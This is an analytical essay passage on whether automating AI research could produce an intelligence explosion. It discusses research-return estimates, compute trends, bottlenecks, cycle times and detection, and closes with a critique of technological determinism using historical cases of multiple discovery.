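The essay puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* shows that this gain depends on how long the model reasons. With extended thinking, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much output, so some of the compute the developer saves in training is instead used each time the model answers a user.

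Evidence also suggests that the gains were uneven. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, limits estimated from older models also fitted newer ones closely. In mathematical reasoning, where reinforcement learning on checkable tasks should help most, the limit kept rising.

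Nobody has measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute. Forethought thinks it probably grows, because small models succeed too rarely for training to build on and stop improving much earlier. The gain from expert routing may also grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies that found factors of 7 and 20, rising with compute. For training on human feedback, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that needed fewer than 20,000 human choices to match an older method's results with 200,000. It extrapolates to a thousandfold saving at a million choices. Both savings are in data, not compute.

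For agents, the evidence is test scores rather than compute. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that one small change to an agent's instructions raised its average scores on ARC-AGI-3 and a maze test but had small, mixed effects on its scores on Terminal-Bench, another agent test. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that a few basic tools account for most of the improvement and that further additions do little for the success rate. This is only a hypothesis, but it is what we would expect if returns to combining parts are thin-tailed. A deliberately minimal agent has solved about 74% of a well-known set of programming problems.

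So the newer work makes fast progress more plausible without showing that gains multiply freely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, which fits poorly with Gundlach and colleagues' account of slow progress at small scale. That figure reflects the effects of developers' private techniques and the peculiarities of individual models, which the experiments left out. But the same paper attributes most of the progress at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its sample.

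### The bill for compute

If most gains appear only at large scale, existing inventions stop becoming more valuable to a developer whose budget stops growing. New ones are also harder for it to recognise, because a method that would give a hundredfold gain at full scale may look ordinary in a small test. Limits on compute would then also slow progress in methods. Conversely, Forethought points out that such inventions become harder to miss as long as somebody keeps paying for more compute. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a clumsy version built in 2026 would obviously beat an LSTM.

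Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Better chips account for only part of this, since performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would spend about $525 billion on one in five years.

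The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The leading companies have outpaced this growth by taking a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing threefold a year.

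The two companies can't keep increasing their compute indefinitely by taking a larger share of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts speeding up economic growth dramatically. Part of the economic transformation would then have to come before the AI that is supposed to cause it. But a slowdown in spending wouldn't stop progress at once, because even a flat budget buys additional chips each year, the chips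 keep improving, and researchers can keep looking for better methods with the compute they have.

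## What happens when AI makes the next AI inventions

Researchers at AI companies now hand part of their own work to AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes some observers who see this as the beginning of the loop that Good described, in which machines design better machines. Others compare it to the switch from paper to digital spreadsheets, or from machine code to modern programming languages. Those tools have made people faster for decades without setting off an explosion. The two sides disagree about whether better AI speeds up research more than the difficulty of finding the remaining ideas slows it down. Economists use an equation to compare these two effects.

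### The research equation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two months, its first two papers have doubled the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

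Many models of the loop use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe whole economies:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- E is research effort, which is roughly the number of researchers, human or artificial.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort doubles the speed of progress. Below 1, it less than doubles it, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
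- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement per year. Above 0, that percentage shrinks as A grows.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so E is proportional to A. Leaving out a constant, the equation becomes:

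dA/dt = A^(1−β) · A^λ = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates, and when λ is smaller, progress slows down. Progress therefore accelerates when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. The sum 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + … stays below about 15, so infinitely many doublings fit within about 15 times the length of the first. A therefore becomes infinite in a finite time, as it does in the continuous-time TAP equation. If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 7% longer than the last, and A keeps growing but is finite at every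 point in time.

| Improvement in A | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 1,024-fold | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| About a millionfold | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| About a trillionfold | 14.0 | 209 |
| Unlimited | 14.9 | never |

The table measures time in units of the first doubling. The two cases end very differently, but the times they take to reach the first thousandfold improvement differ by less than a factor of two. If the first doubling took a month, that improvement would take about seven months in one case and fourteen in the other, and either would be extraordinary. Eth and Davidson make a similar point. They estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guess that full automation could cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were only 0.7, software would still improve about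 thirtyfold within a year, before the slowdown became severe.

The calculation assumes AI that can already do all the research, so it can show what might follow from such an AI, but not that accumulating inventions will produce one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of equally able AI researchers, not increasingly intelligent ones. Ord treats this as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

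### How large r is

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so the estimates of r are based on research done by people. Each estimate is the number of times the efficiency of some kind of software doubled, divided by the number of times the total research effort doubled. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for allocating resources), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists a later estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

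Eth and Davidson then use their judgement to adjust for what these figures leave out. Improvements made after pretraining, such as better tools around a model, multiply with improvements in pretraining, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities don't show up in measures of efficiency, and might plausibly add another factor of two. Their best guess after these adjustments is between 1 and 4. But researchers were getting more and more compute throughout this period, which let them run more experiments and gave them fresh easy ideas to find at each new scale. Assuming a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves the threshold well inside the range.

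The allowance for compute may be too small. Suppose research input is L^(1/3) · K^(2/3), where L is research labour and K is the compute available for experiments. With K fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 26%, and r falls to a third of its previous value. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, which is too low for an explosion. Eth and Davidson reply that with better software each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This reply is good for methods that work equally well at every scale, but weaker for scale-dependent methods like the transformer, which can look ordinary in small tests.

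The equation itself is also open to doubt. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post, raises the concern that people who study AI have relied too heavily on Jones's theory. Each product may need ever more research to keep improving, but entrepreneurs can switch to a new product that still has room to improve. Something like this has happened in AI, where training on checkable tasks brought large gains after years of work on pretraining. If such switches continue, estimates from a single line of research overstate how scarce ideas are.

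### Software, chip design and chip production

The estimates so far hold hardware fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots make more of them. The table gives the paper's estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated each loop. The last column shows how much each loop could multiply effective compute (compute adjusted for software efficiency) before reaching physical limits.

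| Loop | Main delay | Chance on its own | Chance with the earlier loops | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months, to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 75% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 90% | About a hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

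These numbers leave out regulation and conflict, and Forethought calls them very rough. The later loops look more promising partly because hardware research has been so productive. Each doubling of total research effort has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, though the estimate counts money and equipment as well as thinking. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in their design would push r above 1, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

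Two loops can also produce accelerating progress together when neither could alone. Suppose that each time total research effort doubles, software and chips each double 0.6 times. Each is below the threshold for acceleration. But the size of the AI workforce depends on software multiplied by chips, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is above the threshold.

If the software loop stalls, the hardware loops could still produce an explosion, but a sudden one would be much less likely because progress would then depend on chip factories. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down, and the hardware loops take over at a slower pace.

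### Tasks that AI can't do

The main economic objection is that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential step. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that explosive growth depends on full automation, because rapid progress in some tasks can't keep growth accelerating while other essential tasks lag. Charles Jones returned to the argument in 2026, alone and with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

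Suppose AI does 90% of the work of AI research instantly, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, it goes ten times as fast as before, and improving the AI at its own share won't make it any faster. If AI does 99% of the work, the limit is a hundred times the original speed.

The limit is much higher if researchers can make up for too little of one kind of work by doing more of another. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the limit is h^(−1/(1−σ)), where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ (sigma) measures how easily one task substitutes for another. Fixed proportions mean σ = 0. The paper's main estimate is 0.61, which raises the limit from 10 to about 370 at 90% automation, and from 100 to more than 130,000 at 99%. But that estimate comes from models of the whole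 economy, and the paper's plausible range is 0 to 0.83. The objection could therefore be decisive or nearly irrelevant, depending on the value of σ for AI research, which nobody has measured well.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. In their model, progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

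This answers the claim that bottlenecks must prevent an explosion, but it doesn't show that automation will be fast enough. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists say that the intelligence explosion has become "a question of parameters", which seems right. An earlier survey of growth models by Trammell and Korinek found that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself, whereas fully automating production would raise growth dramatically.

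*Efficiency vs Capability* tries to measure whether automation is fast enough for an explosion in AI progress on fixed hardware. Such an explosion needs quick improvement in both *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency*, how much research AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI gets more done on its own tasks but still has to wait for people to finish the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

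The paper estimates capability using the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The paper attributes 46% of that growth to better software and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, which is above 1, but the 95% range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

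Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. The paper estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Of 200,000 random combinations of the paper's inputs, 49% produced an explosion. The input ranges only reflect how far published estimates disagree, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

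The estimates differ widely. The falling cost of running openly available models suggests that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year, which would put the returns at about 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues' results show only 9% a year from scale-independent improvements, which would put the returns at 0.1. The paper gives most weight to the cost of running models, because that determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. This is sensible, but the 3.2-fold figure comes from a small set of models over less than two years. The paper's model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make one more likely.

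### How short the cycle can get

In the research equation, each improvement immediately helps with the next. In practice, developers have to build and train a new model first. Ord calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the *generation time*, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time.

Infinitely many improvements can fit into a limited period only if the time each cycle takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years. If the cycles instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and only finitely many cycles are complete by any given date. The number is also finite if a cycle can never take less than a week, because only about 52 cycles then fit into a year, and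 each brings a finite improvement.

Eth and Davidson argue that training could get shorter as AI improves. If new methods made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute. Ord accepts that the time between AI generations could fall a long way but thinks it very unlikely that it could fall to nearly zero. Some improvement loops already take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its own instructions, but an agent that can't change the underlying model would probably soon run out of useful changes to make.

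Growth can be extremely fast even without a blow-up. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that any fixed delay prevents a blow-up in their version of the research equation, however large r is. With a three-month delay and an r of about 1.4, the total number of doublings itself doubles roughly every six months. A system that had already doubled ten times would reach about 20 doublings after six months and about 40 after a year, making it about a trillion times better than its original level.

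Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the cycle, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once the cycle can get no shorter, and finally level off as improvements run out. The early part would look the same as the start of an explosion, so Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether a process will explode.

### Noticing an explosion in time

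Even if acceleration has begun, it may be hard to recognise. Li and colleagues replace the smooth growth of the research equation with separate improvements that arrive at random times. An explosion still happens if and only if r is above 1, but its date becomes uncertain. They then imagine an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows how fast improvements came at the start. The observer must decide, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, whether progress is accelerating or growing at a steady percentage rate.

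The table shows the results for an r of about 1.4 and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. All times are in months. The last three columns give averages, except for the count of improvements.

| Size of each improvement | 90% range for the explosion | Improvements needed to decide | Time until the decision | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
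| 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can tell while most of the time still remains. If it comes in doublings, the observer can't tell until less than two months remain, and with tenfold jumps, not until about a week remains. This is because a few large steps give the observer few waiting times to compare, and chance has a big effect on each one.

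These are illustrations, not forecasts, and they give the observer information that outsiders lack. Outsiders see occasional model releases instead of every improvement, and they don't know what the pace would have been without AI's help. But real observers can look at evidence that the illustrations leave out, such as what AI systems do inside the companies.

Not knowing r makes the date far more uncertain than chance does. Li and colleagues also try a range of values for r, with a 74% probability that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for a blow-up is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten, because r might be only just above 1, which would make acceleration very gradual.

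### What companies have measured so far

According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

A month earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks count as automated or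 whether the hardest ones are among them.

Those figures show that some AI research is already automated. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large, even if the ratings are generous. But neither figure measures how much faster AI is improving. Forty-five times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much progress, because programmers can write more code than a project needs, and someone still has to choose the experiments, wait for them and interpret the results. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

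Both figures show who supplies the effort, E, in the research equation. They contain no information about λ or β, so they can't show whether r is above 1. OpenAI's measurements have the same limitation. Li and colleagues report that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays in mid-August for every day that a person worked. They also report OpenAI's warning that growing compute makes the results harder to interpret and that people still steer the work. Anthropic has been rapidly increasing its compute too, so even a clear acceleration in its models' progress could come partly from having more chips.

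Full automation would be easier to recognise. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* that he didn't expect it in 2026, but that a model might train its successor from start to finish "within a year or two". He expected this to happen first with a smaller model, because the most advanced ones cost far more and depend on the work of many people. One such successor would show that AI can develop AI without people. We would need to see how long the next few generations take to tell whether the process speeds up or fizzles out.

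## Whether inventions arrive in a fixed order

An explosion of inventions leads to AGI only if AGI is among the things inventors eventually reach. Some writers think it must be, because the laws of nature and economic pressure leave inventors little choice about what to make next. This is *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops along a course that human choices barely alter. A determinist sees inventors as something like explorers, who can be the first to land on an island but can't choose where it is.

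### Inventions that people made more than once

In the classic study *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the American sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, mostly at about the same time. For example, Newton and Leibniz both devised calculus, and four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. At least six men claimed to have independently put electric motors on railways. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, 2010).

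The list is less precise than its exact count suggests. It includes disputed claims, and some of the discoveries it treats as the same were made decades apart. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900.

In a 1961 article quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are multiples in principle. He called discoveries made only once "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". One reason to believe this is that publication prevents duplicates. Once a discovery is widely known, others have little reason to make it again, and rivals who were close to it drop the project. The chemist Henry Cavendish's work provides a rare check, because many of his discoveries were still unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

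But the same reasoning makes it hard for any evidence to count against the hypothesis. If two people make a discovery independently, that supports it, but a discovery made by only one person doesn't weaken it, because someone else might have been close to making the same discovery.

*Progression of the Inevitable*, another piece by Kelly, adds as evidence that technologies appeared in a similar order on separate continents, and that some measured trends, such as Moore's law, hold steady despite attempts to shift them. Moore's law is a poor example because chip makers kept it going only by employing far more researchers, and they could have decided not to pay for them.

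### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that unless people effectively stop doing research and development, they will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He calls this the *technological completion conjecture*. It leaves the order open, because funding decisions can bring one capability forward and push another back. Under the conjecture, a neglected capability will still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

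Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people to develop, however long they try. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues.

Human brains show that matter can produce human-level intelligence, so AGI is very probably possible in the required sense. The conjecture then implies that even a worldwide ban on AGI would eventually fail, as long as scientists kept working on everything else. A ban that lasted forever would prove the conjecture false. But Bostrom's point about neglected capabilities would apply to banned ones too, because AGI would get easier to build as the tools around it improved. The ban might then become much harder to enforce, since anyone with a good computer might one day be able to build AGI, not just the owners of a few giant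 data centres.

Still, the conjecture has no deadline, so AGI in the year 3000 would satisfy it as well as AGI in 2030. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it, and that the results can depend on the order in which technologies arrive. He also allows that a rerun of history might have had no Industrial Revolution, only a slow and steady trickle of inventions. Someone can therefore accept the conjecture and reject both the explosion and the fixed order.

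### The tech tree

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now, like a stream running down into a valley. They think people can put up barriers, but that these only delay development.

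The essay starts from the *tech tree*, a diagram of which inventions depend on which. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before somebody could generate it. Few people dispute such dependencies, but they rarely leave only one possible order. Someone who has to put on socks before shoes and a shirt before a jacket can get dressed in six orders. Drago makes the same point in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, arguing that nobody needs to build bigger arrows before building bigger shields.

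Barnett and colleagues therefore need evidence that inventors have little freedom even where the dependencies allow it. Some of this evidence consists of inventions made at nearly the same time, like those Ogburn and Thomas collected. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephone designs. The patent office recorded Bell's patent application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's papers as the thirty-ninth.

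The rest of the evidence comes from isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the number zero, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but have much the same parts.

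This is good evidence that people with similar needs often arrive at similar solutions, but how similar they are depends on how broadly we describe them. The Aztecs paid with cacao beans and lengths of cloth and the Spanish with coins, so their currencies shared a function but differed in design. Inventions can also develop by different routes. Pottery may have grown out of basket-making in Arizona, but it need not have started that way elsewhere. The timing also differed greatly. In 1519 the Spanish had steel swords, cannon and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none. If AGI is like currency, we should expect many societies to want it and some to build it, but we would not know which design they will choose or in which century they will succeed.

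Barnett and colleagues also argue that bans on technologies without good substitutes fail and that full automation is desirable, but those are separate questions. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, which sells automation and so gains if engineers think automation is coming anyway. Drago, who co-founded a start-up himself and wants AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, objects that nobody would need to recruit for something inevitable. That isn't quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues say people can hasten the outcome. But if a few engineers can change the date, the outcome isn't "inevitable" in the scripted sense.

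### Unused wheels and lost concrete

Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented independently. Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The Maya had places to use them, since they built raised, paved roads, one of which ran almost straight for more than sixty miles.

The usual explanation for why Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but didn't build carts is that they had no large animals to pull carts. Drago finds this inadequate, since people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. A determinist could answer that carts were less useful in a region without oxen or horses, so the Mesoamericans had a different problem and sensibly solved it differently. The toys also support the determinist a little, since they suggest that people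 invented the wheel at least twice, while Ogburn thought they had probably done so only once.

The wheelbarrow is a harder case for Barnett and colleagues' claim that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. Europeans had carts for thousands of years but apparently no wheelbarrows until the Middle Ages, although the device is simple and useful and no missing animal or material held them back.

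Drago's other examples are of lost technologies. The Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Romans made extremely durable concrete, and later builders lost the method for nearly two thousand years. These cases show that technology can go backwards, as in the versions of the TAP equation that include losses. They are weaker evidence against a fixed order, because people did eventually build complicated clockwork and make excellent concrete, so a determinist who expects each invention to arrive sooner or later can treat both losses as delays.

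Drago's deeper complaint is that this reply is always available, because a technology that appears was inevitable, and one that doesn't either will appear later or wasn't advantageous enough to count. Barnett and colleagues do narrow their claim in this way, from technologies in general to those that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. The narrower claim is more plausible, but testing it requires judging how large the advantage is before knowing whether people developed the technology. For example, Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but set it aside because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They may be right, but they made this judgement already knowing that people hadn't developed human cloning.

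### Whether accidents cancel out

Some critics of the tech-tree argument object that a few rare events and people have far more influence than all the rest, so slightly different accidents lead to very different histories. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had treated it as an attack, a nuclear war might have followed, and there might be no AI industry today.

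Small accidents don't necessarily have this effect. Suppose a technology needs a chain of 100 inventions, and each takes ten years on average, give or take ten. If the delays are unrelated, early and late arrivals partly cancel, and the whole chain takes about 1,000 years, give or take 100. The uncertainty grows from ten years to 100, but falls from 100% of the expected time to 10%. So a determinist can be roughly right about the course of history over a millennium and still be unable to say whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2130.

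Accidents cancel out only if no single one is large enough to outweigh the rest. A nuclear war that set technology back 500 years would outweigh all the ordinary delays in the example. The objection is therefore stronger the more likely such catastrophes are. Even if they are likely, the objection mostly casts doubt on when inventions arrive, because survivors who rebuilt an industrial economy might well invent computers again.

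Wars have also separated scientists without destroying their work, which allows a more direct test. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews evidence from the First World War, when scientists on each side could hardly get the other side's journals and the share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike every year until the war ended. If science followed one track, the two groups should have kept working on similar things.

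The Cold War lasted much longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. Around 1990 he consulted a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The Soviet Union had whole schools of mathematics in subjects that Americans had largely neglected.

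These are differences in research topics, and large technologies may converge more than individual theorems do. But the most famous parallels of the period, the atomic bombs and space rockets that both superpowers built, weren't independent. Soviet spies had obtained the American bomb design, and both rocket programmes drew on captured German V-2s.

### The inventions that nobody lists

A list of double discoveries leaves out the inventions that people could have made but didn't. Suppose that inventors in some year could have made 1,000 different things, that they made 100 of them, and that 20 of those had two independent inventors. A historian could fill several pages with the 20 pairs, and readers would think inventions are hard to avoid, because they would see no record of the 900 that nobody made. Drago gives the example of Roman concrete. If the Romans had never invented it, nobody would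 have known that later concrete lacked anything.

Nautilus' *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* warns that hindsight also makes chance discoveries look inevitable, and that nobody knows how many other routes could have led to the same discovery.

Researchers can at least measure how many of the discoveries that people did make had a second discoverer. Clancy collects several attempts:

| What researchers examined | Share with an independent double |
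|---|---|
| Projects of 1,947 academic scientists, surveyed in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, from 2007 | At most 5.6% |
| US patents applied for in about 1996–2012 | About 0.02% |

The protein figure is especially useful because structural biologists normally deposit their results in a confidential database before they publish. The deposits reveal rivals who were working on closely related proteins at the same time, including some who would not be visible in the published record. The patent figure counts only formal disputes over who invented something first, so it probably misses many duplicate inventions.

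Low rates like these are consistent with scientists' common impression that rivals are always about to beat them. In the 1966 survey, 63% of the scientists had been beaten to publication at least once. If the chance of being beaten is 2.5% per project, a scientist who completes 40 projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once. Most scientists can therefore have had this experience even though almost none of their projects had a double.

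Clancy also estimates that if a discoverer gave up, and the chance of somebody else publishing the idea stayed at 2% to 3% a year, there would be a 54% to 67% chance that nobody published it within 20 years. That estimate treats all ideas alike and assumes that the chance doesn't rise as knowledge accumulates. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and uncommon for the rest. Companies spend enormous sums in pursuit of AGI, so it belongs with the big ideas, and the low average rates are weak evidence that it would depend on a single discoverer. They matter more for the obscure components that AGI might need, because an unfashionable idea may have had only one person working on it.

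### What a double discovery proves

Merton acknowledged the limits of his own evidence in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), writing that multiple discoveries make a discovery inevitable only under conditions that researchers had hardly identified. Historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many capable people have to work on a problem before a solution becomes likely.

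Suppose that 20 independent teams are working on a problem and that each has a 10% chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If one team disbands, the chance falls only to 86%, so no team is indispensable. But if funders support only two teams, the chance is 19%. Merton worried that governments might prevent discoveries, at least for a while, by cutting "wasteful duplication."

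A double discovery is good evidence that, in a society where enough people were already looking for an invention, it didn't depend on one particular person. If Bell had died young, Gray would probably have given Americans the telephone. But their double discovery doesn't show that somebody would have invented it in a society without telegraph companies, patents or investors, because both men worked in a society that had all three.

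Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of less talented scientists, who would eventually make the same discoveries between them. If he was right, the absence of a genius may delay those discoveries by a long time but wouldn't prevent them.

### Why rival AI teams count as fewer than they seem

In AI, several companies often reach similar results within months of one another. This does not show that the technology was bound to appear, because the teams share most of their inputs. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their models on it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses versions of parts that DeepSeek had described. Researchers move between companies, which offer large sums to hire them. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly added another half a billion. Many of the companies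 also buy their chips from NVIDIA.

Suppose the 20 teams, each with a 10% chance of success, all follow the same published recipe, which works either for everybody or for nobody. The chance that anyone succeeds is then 10%, instead of the 88% it would be if their chances were independent. If the recipe works, all 20 succeed at about the same time, and an observer might well call the invention inevitable, although there was a 90% chance that every team would fail.

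Real AI teams fall between these extremes, since they share a great deal but also try different things. Their near-simultaneous successes are much better evidence that no single company is essential than that the field as a whole had to develop as it did. If one leading company closed tomorrow, its rivals would have most of the same knowledge and could hire its staff. But because the teams share so much, their arriving at the same invention is weaker evidence that the field had no other path.

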